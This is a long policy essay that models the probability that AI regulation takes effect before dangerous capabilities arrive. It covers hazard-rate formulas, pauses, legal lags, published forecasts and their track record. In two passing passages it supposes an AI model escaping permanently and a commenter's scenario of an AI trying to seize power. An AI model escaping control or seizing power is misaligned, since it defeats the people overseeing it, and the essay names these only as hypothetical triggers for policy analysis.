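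In Gan's model, three competing companies finish takeoff in 18 months. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. If only one company slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way and the industry gets only part of the benefit. The 51-month delay is far longer than the American lead over China allows, so the common rule would also have to bind Chinese companies.

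### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Companies keep installing chips during a pause, so they can develop AI faster when it ends. The AI Futures Project calls this unused capacity "dry tinder" and worries about it mainly in long international pauses, but under Gan's assumptions the buildup is significant after a single year.

Suppose all companies stop capability research for 12 months at the start of takeoff, then resume it with half their computing power. They now have four times as much computing power as before the pause, so research runs twice as fast at each level of capability. Takeoff finishes after 23.2 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause gives lawmakers only 5.2 more months before the most capable systems arrive, though the year would still produce safety research.

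A government could keep the full delay by also limiting research after the pause. In Gan's plan, companies return to research with only an eighth of their computing power. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* proposes a more drastic solution, which is to stop making chips that can train frontier models, but that would require worldwide controls on the supply chain.

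### Whether slowing down needs a law first

A slowdown can give lawmakers more time only if it starts before they finish. A slowdown that depends on a new law can't begin until *L* + *I* has elapsed, so it can't give that law more time, though it might help a stricter law or a treaty arrive in time.

Amodei wants companies to set standards together while Congress works on legislation, because "passing laws can take time" (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*), but American competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an illegal agreement to limit output or innovation. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so the firm suggests that companies involve the government and says Congress may need to create a new exemption. One company can still slow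 down alone, though in Gan's model that achieves much less than a joint slowdown.

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a slowdown immediately and with little preparation, though some options may need approval from Congress. The legal basis for such an order is uncertain. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or limits on capability. The president could try to use emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act, but companies could challenge the order in court. Trump has also shown no wish to issue one.

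If Congress has to act, even a law that moved at California's pace would not take effect until the end of 2027. Takeoff, which starts with the automated coder, might have begun by then. In August, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave median dates for the automated coder from 2027 to 2030, and in November they moved their forecasts earlier.

Governments can shorten the wait by preparing before they decide whether to slow AI down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the harm, but argue that their preferred way of slowing it will be impossible without preparation. They recommend improving the government's ability to understand automated AI research and developing ways to verify what companies do. The AI Futures Project suggests a trial in which companies use 5–20% of their computing power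 for published safety research.

Auditors would also need access to the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, but TheZvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. A government that relied on these evaluators to enforce a compute floor would first have to secure that access.

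## Calculating the probability and testing its assumptions

To calculate P(*R* < *C*), a forecaster has to estimate how likely the trigger and the capability are to arrive on each possible date, and how long governments need to turn a trigger into working rules. The simplest model uses three numbers: a constant hazard rate *r* for the trigger, a constant hazard rate *c* for the capability, and a fixed lag *L* between the trigger and working rules. *L* now includes both the legislative and implementation lags.

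A yearly hazard rate is higher than the annual probability it implies. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the probability that the event happens within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

Forecasters usually give a median date instead of a rate. If the rate is constant, the conversion is simple:

rate = ln 2 / median ≈ 0.693 / median

A median of two years corresponds to a rate of 0.347 a year, and a median of five years to 0.139.

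### Deriving the formula

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Competing Exponentials* (2013), a university lesson on probability, shows that when several events each have a constant rate, the chance that a given one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. If the trigger has rate *r* and the capability has rate *c*, the trigger therefore comes first with probability *r*/(*r* + *c*).

That is not enough for regulation to arrive in time, because the capability must also stay away for another *L* years while officials make the rules work. The lesson uses a "fresh start" property of these waiting times. However long the race has lasted, the remaining waits have the same distribution as they had at the start. When the trigger comes, the chance that the capability takes at least *L* more years is therefore e^(−*cL*), whether the trigger took one year or ten. Multiplying the two probabilities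 gives

P(*R* < *C*) = e^(−*cL*) × *r* / (*r* + *c*)

The probability density of the trigger coming at date *s* is *r*e^(−*rs*), and the probability that the capability has still not arrived when the rules start is e^(−*c*(*s* + *L*)). Multiplying these terms and integrating over *s* from zero to infinity gives the same formula.

A worked exercise from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, NTNU's *Solution*, derives the version without a lag and adds a time limit. With a lag included, the chance that working rules arrive first and also arrive within *t* years is the formula's result multiplied by

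1 − e^(−(*r* + *c*)(*t* − *L*))

This matters for testing a forecast because P(*R* < *C*) has no end date, so a forecaster can always ask for more time.

### A worked example

Suppose the trigger has a median of two years, the lag is two years, and the capability has a median of five years. The trigger comes first with probability 0.347/(0.347 + 0.139), or 71%. If it does, the probability that the capability has still not arrived two years later is e^(−0.277), or 76%. Regulation therefore arrives in time with probability 0.71 × 0.76, or about 54%. The probability that it arrives both in time and within five years is about 42%.

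| Trigger and lag | Capability median 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger median 2 years, lag 2 years | 25% | 54% | 85% |
| Trigger median 2 years, lag 1 year | 35% | 62% | 88% |
| Trigger median 1 year, lag 2 years | 33% | 63% | 89% |
| Trigger has already happened, lag 2 years | 50% | 76% | 93% |

All these inputs are illustrations, not estimates. The capability medians roughly cover the range of published forecasts, from 2028 for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus to 2050 for AGI among surveyed experts. A two-year lag is close to the 667 days that New York will have taken from introducing the RAISE Act to applying its duties. The two-year median for the trigger has the least evidence behind it, because nobody has a good way to measure how close a government is to changing its mind.

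The result depends more on the capability date than on anything else in the table. When that date is near, the lag also limits the probability, even if a political breakthrough happens immediately. With a capability median of two years and a lag of two years, a trigger today gives regulation only an even chance of arriving in time. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which suggests a median of a year or less. With a median of one year, the formula gives 8%, or 25% if the trigger has already happened.

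A slowdown that starts immediately and delays the capability by a year has the same effect as cutting the lag by a year, so the table's second row gives the probabilities for both. If the capability is expected soon, either change raises the probability that regulation arrives first by ten percentage points.

### Whether a trigger comes and the rules work

The formula assumes that a trigger will come eventually and that the rules it leads to will be effective, but both could fail. If *q* is the chance that a trigger ever comes and *w* is the chance that the resulting rules really lower the risk, then

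P(effective regulation in time) = *q* × *w* × e^(−*cL*) × *r* / (*r* + *c*)

If *q* is 80% and *w* is 50%, again only as an illustration, the first row of the table falls to 10%, 22% and 34%.

The trigger median has to describe only the cases in which a trigger comes. Otherwise the chance that none comes is counted twice. If that chance is 20%, and the median is two years when a trigger does come, the overall median is about 2.8 years. A forecaster who put 2.8 years into the formula and also multiplied by 80% would get too low an answer.

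The value of *w* is also a simplification, because rules may remove only part of a risk. If rules that arrive in time remove a quarter of the risk, the expected reduction with a five-year capability median is 0.8 × 0.54 × 0.25, or about 11% of the risk.

Some dangers need an international agreement, which takes longer. Guest estimates four years from a risk awareness moment to a signed agreement. With a median of two years for the trigger, this gives probabilities of 13%, 41% and 79%. Multiplying by his 40% chance of serious talks reduces them to 5%, 16% and 32%, before accounting for slow ratification or cheating.

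### Rates that change over time

With a constant hazard rate, a capability that has not arrived by 2030 is no more likely to arrive in 2031 than it was to arrive in 2027. This is implausible for AI, because each advance makes the next one easier to reach. In Gan's full-speed scenario, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI, and about three months to get the rest of the way. The trigger's rate also changes as presidents and majorities change.

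When the rates vary, there is usually no short formula for the probability, so forecasters run a simulation. A computer randomly draws a trigger date, a lag and a capability date from distributions the forecaster chose, then checks whether the rules came first. It repeats this thousands of times, and the estimate is the share of runs in which the rules came first. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* uses 10,000 draws. With that many, chance error in an estimated probability is at most about one percentage point either way, but more draws would not correct a badly chosen distribution.

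The choice matters a great deal for the capability date. The next table keeps the trigger median and the lag at two years and changes only how the uncertainty about the capability date is spread around its median.

| Capability date | Median 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 25% | 54% | 85% |
| Hazard rate that rises in proportion to time | 14% | 57% | 95% |
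| No uncertainty about the date | 0% | 65% | Over 99% |

Assuming that the capability arrives at a constant rate overestimates the chance that regulation arrives first when the capability is near. With a median of two years, a constant rate gives an 18% chance that the capability takes more than five years, and regulation arrives first mainly in those cases. A rising rate makes such long delays much less likely. If the capability is far away, a rising rate instead makes regulation more likely to arrive first, because it removes most of the chance that the capability arrives surprisingly early.

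The spread of possible trigger dates matters less, at least if the capability's rate is constant. Suppose a trigger is certain to come when a new American president takes office in January 2029, about two years away, and can't come sooner. The probabilities are then 25%, 57% and 87%, almost the same as in the original example. But if the capability's rate is rising, waiting until 2029 lowers the probability from 14% to 6% with a two-year capability median.

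Lags also vary, from less than a year in California to more than five years in the EU. A government that needs one year three times out of four, and five years otherwise, has an average lag of two years. With a two-year capability median and constant rates, its chance of regulating in time is 29%, compared with 25% for a government that always takes two years. Variation raises the chance because each extra year of delay reduces it by less than the year before.

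A trigger can also fade before it produces a law. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes the game Intelligence Rising, in which players sometimes take strong action on AI safety early and then turn to other goals. In most games, companies' progress outpaced governments' ability to plan for it. This second result is weak evidence about the real world, because the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted first. The players' turn to other goals is a little more informative, because it depended on their own choices.

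If half of all triggers fade without leading to regulation and new ones keep coming at the same rate, successful triggers arrive half as often. The median wait for one then doubles from two years to four. With a median of five years until transformative AI, the probability that regulation arrives first falls from 54% to 42%.

### When the two dates depend on each other

The calculations so far treat the trigger and the capability as independent, so knowing one date would not help predict the other. This assumption is probably wrong, because fast progress produces alarming models and incidents, which may bring the trigger forward. If progress is slow, voters and politicians may stay calm for many years.

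Suppose two worlds are equally likely. The capability median is two years in the fast world and 20 years in the slow world. The lag is two years in both.

| Trigger median | Fast world | Slow world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years in both worlds | 25% | 85% | 55% |
| 6 months in the fast world, 10 years in the slow one | 40% | 62% | 51% |

Faster alarm in the fast world adds 15 points, and slower alarm in the slow world takes away 23. The average hardly moves because the two worlds have equal weight. If the fast world instead has an 80% chance, connecting the two dates raises the average from 37% to 44%. At a 60% chance, the connection doesn't change the average.

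The connection also affects which actions help most. In the fast world, a trigger alarms governments after about six months, so halving that wait raises the probability only from 40% to 44%. Halving the lag raises it to 57%. In the slow world, halving the lag adds about two percentage points, while bringing the trigger forward from ten years to five adds 12. Drafting laws and training inspectors in advance therefore helps most if capabilities are near, while persuading governments to act matters more if capabilities are far away.

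Nobody knows which of the two worlds is real, so a cautious government could plan for the worse one instead of averaging them. Gan takes this approach in his work on risk ceilings, where he counts a promise as a guarantee only if it holds for every value of the unknown quantity that the regulator can't rule out. By that standard, the relevant figure in the second row is 40%. But somebody can nearly always describe a worse world, so the government has to decide which ones are too unlikely to plan for.

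In the worst kind of dependence, the event that triggers regulation is also the arrival of the dangerous capability, which leaves no time to regulate. For example, the first incident that convinces a government might be a model that escapes permanently. *Stopping Times Occurring Simultaneously* (2021) studies pairs of random times that have a nonzero chance of coinciding, and uses a model by the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin for simple cases. Suppose such shared events make up half of the capability's hazard rate, while the overall medians stay the same. With a two-year trigger median and a two-year lag, the probability that regulation arrives first falls from 25% to 17% if the capability median is two years, and from 54% to 51% if it is five.

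Forecasts can also change when the events they predict happen. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent to AI and may make regulation seem more urgent. They compare this with Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, which partly fulfilled itself because chip makers began to treat it as a schedule. A widely believed forecast of very powerful AI in 2028 could bring both the capability and the trigger forward, so it could raise or lower P(*R* < *C*).

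### Multiplying long chains of stages

A more detailed estimate might split the path to regulation into six stages: a triggering event occurs, Congress passes a bill, the president signs it, officials write the detailed rules, an authority enforces them, and the rules lower the risk. If each stage has a 70% chance, the chance of completing all six is about 12%. Splitting the same path into ten stages and giving each 70% would lower the estimate to about 3%, only because there are more stages to multiply.

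Multiplication is correct when each probability takes the success of all earlier stages into account. The trouble starts when people estimate each stage on its own. Suppose there is an even chance that the government is determined to regulate AI, in which case every stage has a 95% chance. If the government is reluctant, every stage has a 45% chance. Each stage still has a 70% chance on average, but the chance of completing all six is now

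0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.45⁶ ≈ 37%

That is three times the simple product. Once Congress has passed a strong bill over heavy lobbying, the government is probably the determined kind, which makes the later stages much more likely. People find it hard to make this adjustment by intuition, because they have to imagine how they would see the world after several events they thought unlikely had already happened.

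Assuming independence can also make regulation look too likely. If three governments each have a 30% chance of adopting rules strong enough to prevent a catastrophe, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 66%. But they watch the same incidents and deal with the same companies. If all three would make the same decision, the chance is still 30%.

The short formula multiplies only a few factors, but even these may depend on each other. A government frightened into acting within weeks may write worse rules than one that has two years, so a shorter lag could lower *w*. Fear could also produce a much stronger law than normal politics would allow. A simulation can include either effect by drawing the lag and the quality of the rules from a joint distribution, though the forecaster would mostly be guessing how strongly the two are linked.

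### How precise the answer can be

A sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions most affect a forecast. METR ran one on its eight-parameter model for forecasting automated AI research. It set one parameter at a time to different values, drew the others at random, and recorded how the median date moved. Two parameters had large effects: how quickly further software improvements become harder to find, and how much progress it takes to automate more of the work. The rest had modest effects.

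A simpler version for regulation changes one input at a time and holds the others at their central values. The central case, which assumes a median of five years until the capability arrives, gives a probability of 22%. The ranges are again illustrative.

| Input | Central value | Range tried | Chance of effective regulation in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability median | 5 years | 2 to 20 years | 10% to 34% |
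| Trigger median | 2 years | 10 years to 6 months | 10% to 28% |
| Lag | 2 years | 5 years to 1 year | 14% to 25% |
| Chance that a trigger ever comes | 80% | 50% to 100% | 14% to 27% |
| Chance that the rules work | 50% | 20% to 80% | 9% to 35% |

In this calculation, whether the rules work matters about as much as when the capability arrives. Forecasters have put far more effort into the capability date, so better evidence on which rules work might improve the estimate more than another AI timeline would. This conclusion depends on the ranges used, and someone who is sure that strict rules would work will disagree with it.

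The result is below 1% if every input takes its worst value and about 75% if every input takes its best. Neither extreme is very likely, but a single figure of 22% doesn't show how much of the range between them remains plausible.

Sarma and colleagues rate specific predictions of when AGI will arrive as low in robustness, because they have no track record and depend heavily on uncertain parameters. They rate the growth of computing power and the general shift towards earlier forecasts as high in robustness. Their ratings concern how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurate any forecast will be. Calculating P(*R* < *C*) requires one of these low-rated arrival dates, as well as political guesses that are no better tested.

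Revising a model can change the estimated probability as much as real events can. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's earlier models had, partly because it assumed less help from AI before that point. Adding the same delay to a capability median of two years would move it to between five and seven, and raise P(*R* < *C*) from 25% to between 54% and 64%, even if politics stayed the same. Later revisions, in 2026, moved the forecast earlier.

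It is therefore more honest to report a range than a figure to the nearest percentage point, and to include the definition of *C* and the assumptions that produce each end of the range. Estimates of how different policies would change the probability can still be useful when the overall probability is very uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that a forecast of a 20% chance helps officials little unless they also know whether a particular decision would change that chance, and recommend asking conditional questions.

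A legislator might ask whether to shorten the lag by paying for a regulator's staff before its law takes effect. In the original example, with constant rates and a two-year lag, each month cut from the lag raises P(*R* < *C*) by about 0.7 percentage points if the capability median is two years, and by about 0.2 points if it is 20 years.

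## Published estimates and how they have fared

Hardly anyone has published an estimate of P(*R* < *C*). A 2023 report written under the Bristol AI Safety Centre comes closest, and its author also gave the 44% chance that the United States was already past its risk awareness moment. Most other forecasters have estimated only one side of the comparison, usually the chance that a certain law or treaty will exist by a certain date.

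### The Bristol report's 40%

The Bristol author asked whether CHARTS, the agreement Guest proposed to limit dangerous training runs, could be working before it stopped being useful. The answer was "at least a 40% chance", based on these inputs:

| Input | Estimate |
|---|---|
| US risk awareness moment already under way in 2023 | 44% |
| Chinese moment already under way in 2023 | 57% (54% in the report's summary) |
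| A moment by 2026, if none had come yet | 60% |
| Time from the moment to an agreement | About 4 years |
| Time from enactment to working oversight | 6 to 12 months |
| Transformative AI | 10% by 2025, 50% by 2045, 90% some time after 2070 |

The four-year estimate comes from Guest's reference classes. The author's own first guess was one to two years. The capability dates come from a review of other people's forecasts. Transformative AI here means software that could raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to over 20%.

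The published version has no calculation that leads from these inputs to 40%, but it is easy to try one. If the chance of transformative AI rises evenly between 2025 and 2045, it goes up by two percentage points a year. An agreement that began with a moment in 2023 would be working by 2028, when there would still be an 84% chance that transformative AI had not arrived. A moment in 2026 would lead to working oversight in 2031, when the chance would be 78%. With the American figures, the probability of an agreement in time is

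0.44 × 0.84 + 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.78 ≈ 63%

The 40% is compatible with the inputs, because the author wrote "at least", but it does not follow from them. Counting only a moment that had already begun gives 37%. If a moment in either country is enough, as Guest thought possible, and the two are independent, the result rises to about 80%. Using one figure for China rather than the other changes that result by less than a percentage point.

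The 63% would fall to 55% if the agreement became useless five years before transformative AI arrived, as it might. Guest also gave a 40% chance that serious talks would follow the risk awareness moments, which would cut 63% to 25%. The Bristol author's 40% lies within this range, but it is a judgement about whether there would be enough time, not about whether governments would sign anything.

The capability dates hardly mattered in 2023, because the author was sceptical of short timelines and assumed that transformative AI would probably come long after 2031, but they matter a great deal now. The United States had probably not reached its moment by December 2026, so the calculation restarts from January 2027. The table below is based on four years for talks, nine months to set up oversight, and a constant hazard rate for the capability, as in the formula for P(*R* < *C*). It uses the end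 of 2027 as the median date for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Capability and median date | Moment in January 2027 | 60% chance of a moment, in mid-2028 | The same, with a 40% chance of serious talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, end of 2027 | 4% | 1% | Under 1% |
| "Weakly general AI", August 2028 | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| "First general AI system", October 2032 | 57% | 28% | 11% |
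| AGI in the expert survey, 2050 | 87% | 50% | 20% |

The Bristol estimate is therefore plausible only to someone who expects the relevant capability in the 2030s or later. Shortening the talks to 18 months, in line with the author's first guess, would raise the top figure in the second column from 4% to 21%, which is not enough to change that conclusion.

### Whether national policy could matter before 2030

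In late 2022, an online essay about how AI governance should depend on the date of AGI gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI came before 2030. Its lead author argued that politicians act only once their constituents care, and that the necessary change in US public opinion would probably take more than seven years. The lead author concluded that people who expected AGI early should concentrate on persuading the companies building it.

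A lot depends on what counts as "strong". In the comments, the author gave two examples: a government could make developers isolate their most advanced models during training, or require every training run to follow set rules or tests.

One commenter replied that policy could change rapidly if AI systems became much better at acting on their own, or if one tried to seize power. The commenter added that governments would be important just before AGI unless takeoff lasted only weeks. The author answered that 30% was already quite a high chance of strong effects, because so many conditions had to be met at once.

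Another commenter objected to treating company policy and government policy as alternatives. The commenter wrote that companies seldom adopt costly safeguards at the request of campaigners, but do so when a powerful state threatens fines or makes safeguards a condition of selling there. The behaviour of the less careful companies would then depend on national law.

A third commenter pointed to the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft. The author accepted that the EU might act ambitiously, since its officials worry less about voters than national politicians do, but doubted that European rules would prevent the worst risks from British and American companies. The author expected national governments to do only enough to satisfy voters and the main interest groups on subjects that many voters care about.

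That last prediction fits the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 fairly well, but the claim about public opinion looks too pessimistic. Within less than four years, rather than seven, 64% of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, and members of both parties sponsored a bill that would let officials suspend a dangerous model.

The EU has gone further. Its testing duty for the most capable models comes close to the author's second example, and the Commission can now enforce it. It is less clear whether this has had a strong effect. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. This may be partly because the scope of the reporting duty is legally uncertain.

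Nobody can score the 70% estimate yet, because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2030. Even then, people could disagree about what it meant. The author treated it as an ordinary probability when answering the first commenter, but the percentages attached to the essay's recommendations are the chance that a strategy is more promising under early AGI than under late AGI. One reader complained that they couldn't tell what the numbers meant.

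### What European experts expected

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, put similar questions to a panel of European policymakers, academics, campaigners and a few people from industry. The panel answered between April and June 2024, before the AI Act entered into force, but the results did not appear until December 2025.

The panel considered whether "robust instruments of global AI governance" would exist by the end of the decade through "multilateral international treaties or governance bodies". Of the 22 who answered, six thought this likely or very likely, eight were neutral, and eight thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The average was 2.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. The 27% who answered likely or very likely can't be read as the panel's probability of global rules, because someone who puts the chance at 60% and someone who puts it at 90%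 may both tick "likely".

They were more confident that the law would fall behind. Eighteen of the 22 thought AI would probably develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. Ten thought it unlikely or very unlikely that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger models "in the next few years", and nine were neutral. Ojanen and colleagues say that events have since confirmed the doubts about restrictions. That is true of lasting restrictions, though Fable 5 was briefly suspended.

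The statement about global governance will be hard to score even in 2030, because nobody defined "robust". The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and a generous judge might already count it as robust governance. The panel was also small and unrepresentative. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 experts, but only 22 answered the first questionnaire, and only two of those worked in industry.

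In the second questionnaire, the panel rated what would keep EU rules useful as AI changes. Two-thirds called enough resources for enforcement very important, more than for any other option, including a technology-neutral definition of AI. If they are right, a forecast of when a law will pass leaves out much of what determines the regulation date.

### The 2023 workshop

Crowds of forecasters do well on specific near-term events but struggle with the broad questions policymakers ask, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020). One solution is to split a broad question into smaller ones with outcomes that anyone can check.

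In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, tried this at a two-day workshop with about 20 forecasters and specialists. On average, five or six people answered each question. The figures below are medians.

| Event | Forecast | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on computing power for training, by 2025 | 10%, or 30% after a moderate catastrophe | Did not happen |
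| Required reporting of large training runs, by 2026 | 15% | Began in October 2023, ended in January 2025 |
| US limits on computing power for training, by 2027 | 15% | None |
| Three of the largest companies jointly promise to constrain AI development or deployment, before 2027 | 50% | Arguably happened in May 2024 |
| US–China treaty on mutual transparency about large training runs, by 2030 | 16% | Still open |

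The workshop's most instructive forecast was that a reporting requirement was unlikely even by 2026. Biden introduced one within about six months of the workshop, and Trump later revoked it. The forecast was wrong if the requirement only had to begin by 2026, but right if it still had to be in force then, which matters more for regulating AI in time.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. This resembles a joint commitment to constrain development, but the companies set the limits themselves.

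The workshop's participants also estimated that a warning shot, in the form of a moderate catastrophe, would triple the chance of limits on computing power by 2025. They put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 80%, but their definition required only a disaster that led one senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face might meet that definition if it counts as a disaster. Almost five months later, the United States had no limits on computing power, but one case is weak evidence about whether an incident makes them more likely.

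### Questions about American law

The clearest test so far is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. To count, a law had to impose binding requirements aimed specifically at AI, such as a safety standard or a ban on certain uses. Executive orders and research funding didn't count. The final forecast was a 1% chance, and no such law passed.

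Congress did pass one law about AI in that time, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026). The RAND Forecasting Initiative had explained in its question that this bill dealt with content and did not directly regulate AI systems. Without such an explanation, people could argue about the outcome. Someone might think, for example, that the Act was enough for a yes on Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, which stood at 5% in January 2025 with only four forecasters.

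In late 2025, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave a 6% chance that a law banning AI or limiting its training or use would pass by the end of the year, according to the financial data site Quiver. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had become law months earlier, so the traders evidently didn't expect it to count as such a law.

Forecasters gave higher odds for 2026 and beyond:

| Question | Forecast | Record by early December 2026 |
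|---|---|---|
| Statute or executive order with a new AI safety requirement, in 2026 | 21% in July 2026 | None |
| Law restricting products that use large language models, by 1 January 2027 | 32% in March 2026 | None |
| Law overriding state AI rules, by 3 January 2027 | 24% in March 2026 | None |
| Law restricting models above a certain size or amount of computing power, by 3 January 2027 | 26% in February 2026 | None |
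| Law, regulation or order "mandating safety checks for AI models", before 20 January 2029 | 35% in August 2025 | Still open |

The 21% comes from 820 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. A copy of the question on Manifold, where people bet with play money, stood at 26% in May. According to Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, the measure must introduce "at least one new AI safety requirement" on a private organisation that develops or deploys models, such as mandatory risk assessments, safety tests or incident reports.

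Trump's executive order of 1 June created no such requirement, because its reviews are voluntary. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the proposal that OpenAI published the next day. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 was compulsory but used an existing law. A forecaster could therefore be right about this question and still be surprised by how forcefully the government acted.

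The 32% estimate has the opposite problem, because a law could count without making AI safer. Under the terms of Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a law that restricts Americans' use of foreign language models counts, so a ban on Chinese chatbots might qualify.

The odds on restricting large models come from Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, where so few people had traded that one person could move them. The odds on state law come from Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, which would also resolve as yes if Congress blocked only some kinds of state AI rules. Such a block might delay effective regulation. The last row is from Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), a question about whether the forecast itself would rise, which it did not.

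None of these questions covers state laws, the source of most binding American rules on frontier AI. Developers' legal duties can therefore grow even if every forecast about Congress is correct. California, New York and Illinois have all passed such laws, and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Governor Newsom signed two more in 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

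### Questions about treaties and pauses

Metaculus has also asked whether the United States and China will join any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". In October 2024, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* recorded a 1% chance for 2025, 20% for 2030 and 30% for 2035. By August 2025, the forecasts on Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* had fallen to 16% for 2030 and 25% for 2035. The 2025 deadline passed without a treaty.

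Those later figures imply that, if there is no treaty by 2030, the chance of one in the following five years is about 11%. The forecasters therefore thought a treaty less likely in a typical year after 2030 than in a typical year before it, which counts against the hope that governments will agree once AI becomes more dangerous.

A narrower Metaculus question, about a US–China treaty to limit AGI before 2030, stood at 5% in June 2026. Part of the gap between 5% and 16% probably comes from the wording, since a treaty could monitor AI without limiting it. The two countries' leaders agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Neither that dialogue nor the incident channel they agreed on in September is a treaty, but a later agreement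 to share incident information might lead to a dispute over whether it "monitors" development.

Traders on Manifold were more hopeful about a longer period. In March 2026, they gave a 23% chance of a seriously enforced international moratorium on frontier AGI before 2034. Either a treaty or coordinated national policies could count. Only a few people had traded, so this is weaker evidence than the Metaculus forecasts.

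Forecasters did not expect companies to pause either. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) asked whether one of these companies would stop all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons before 2026, and 85 forecasters put the probability at 2.5%. No company did so by the deadline, but less than nine months later OpenAI announced that it would pause training of its most capable models. The forecast came close to being wrong, although the announcement might not have counted even before the deadline, because OpenAI did not define the pause by the size of the training run.

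### How much the record can prove

Five forecasts have come due with fairly clear outcomes: the 1% for a federal law, the 6% on Kalshi, the 1% for a treaty, the 2.5% for a pause and the workshop's 10% for limits on computing power. None of the events happened. If the forecasts were correct and independent, there was an 81% chance of that result. If every true probability had been three times as high, the chance would still have been about 50%. So the record gives very little reason to trust these forecasts over much more hopeful ones.

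If the four forecasts for the end of 2026 also resolve as no, they will add little evidence about how accurate such forecasts are. With probabilities between 21% and 32%, there would be about a 30% chance that none of the four events happened, even if they were independent. The chance is higher than that because a single federal law could satisfy several of them.

The broader estimates may never be scored. The Bristol author gave a 60% chance of a risk awareness moment by 2026. That date has arrived, but such moments are too hard to recognise for anyone to score the estimate. Scoring Barnett's forecast for 2035 requires judging whether the rules are "sensible". The experts surveyed by Romanosky and colleagues doubted that the federal government would adopt "comprehensive" measures within five to ten years, so scoring their forecast in the 2030s will require deciding what they meant by that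 word.

Even the precise questions are mostly about when a government will adopt a rule, not when anyone will enforce it. A law signed in December 2028 would count under the 35% forecast for mandatory safety checks, but if its duties took as long to start as those in New York's RAISE Act, developers would not have to comply until around the beginning of 2030.

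## Regulating before the evidence or waiting for it

A legislator who doesn't know when dangerous AI will arrive still has to decide whether to write rules now or wait until the danger is clearer. Rules written early may address the wrong problem, but if legislators wait, dangerous AI may arrive before the rules do. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma. The better choice depends on how much warning there will be and how much lasting harm a mistaken law would do.

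### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball, an American policy writer who later became the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, argued for waiting when California was considering SB 1047 in 2024. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, he called the bill premature. He argued that if models began to show dangerous abilities, legislators could aim a law at the risks that had appeared. The evidence would also probably prompt the federal government to act, and he thought it was better suited than a state to regulate frontier AI. He didn't want to set a precedent of regulating new technologies on speculation, and he noted that AI progress had stalled before and might stall again.

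Supporters of SB 1047 answered that by the time the evidence came, it would be too late. Ball replied that this could be true only if three things happened together:

- Models would have to leap from almost harmless to catastrophic.
- The dangerous models would have to be uncontrolled, because their developers guarded them badly or released them openly, or because a malicious group built its own.
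- Governments would have to remain indifferent while all this happened, probably over 6 to 18 months.

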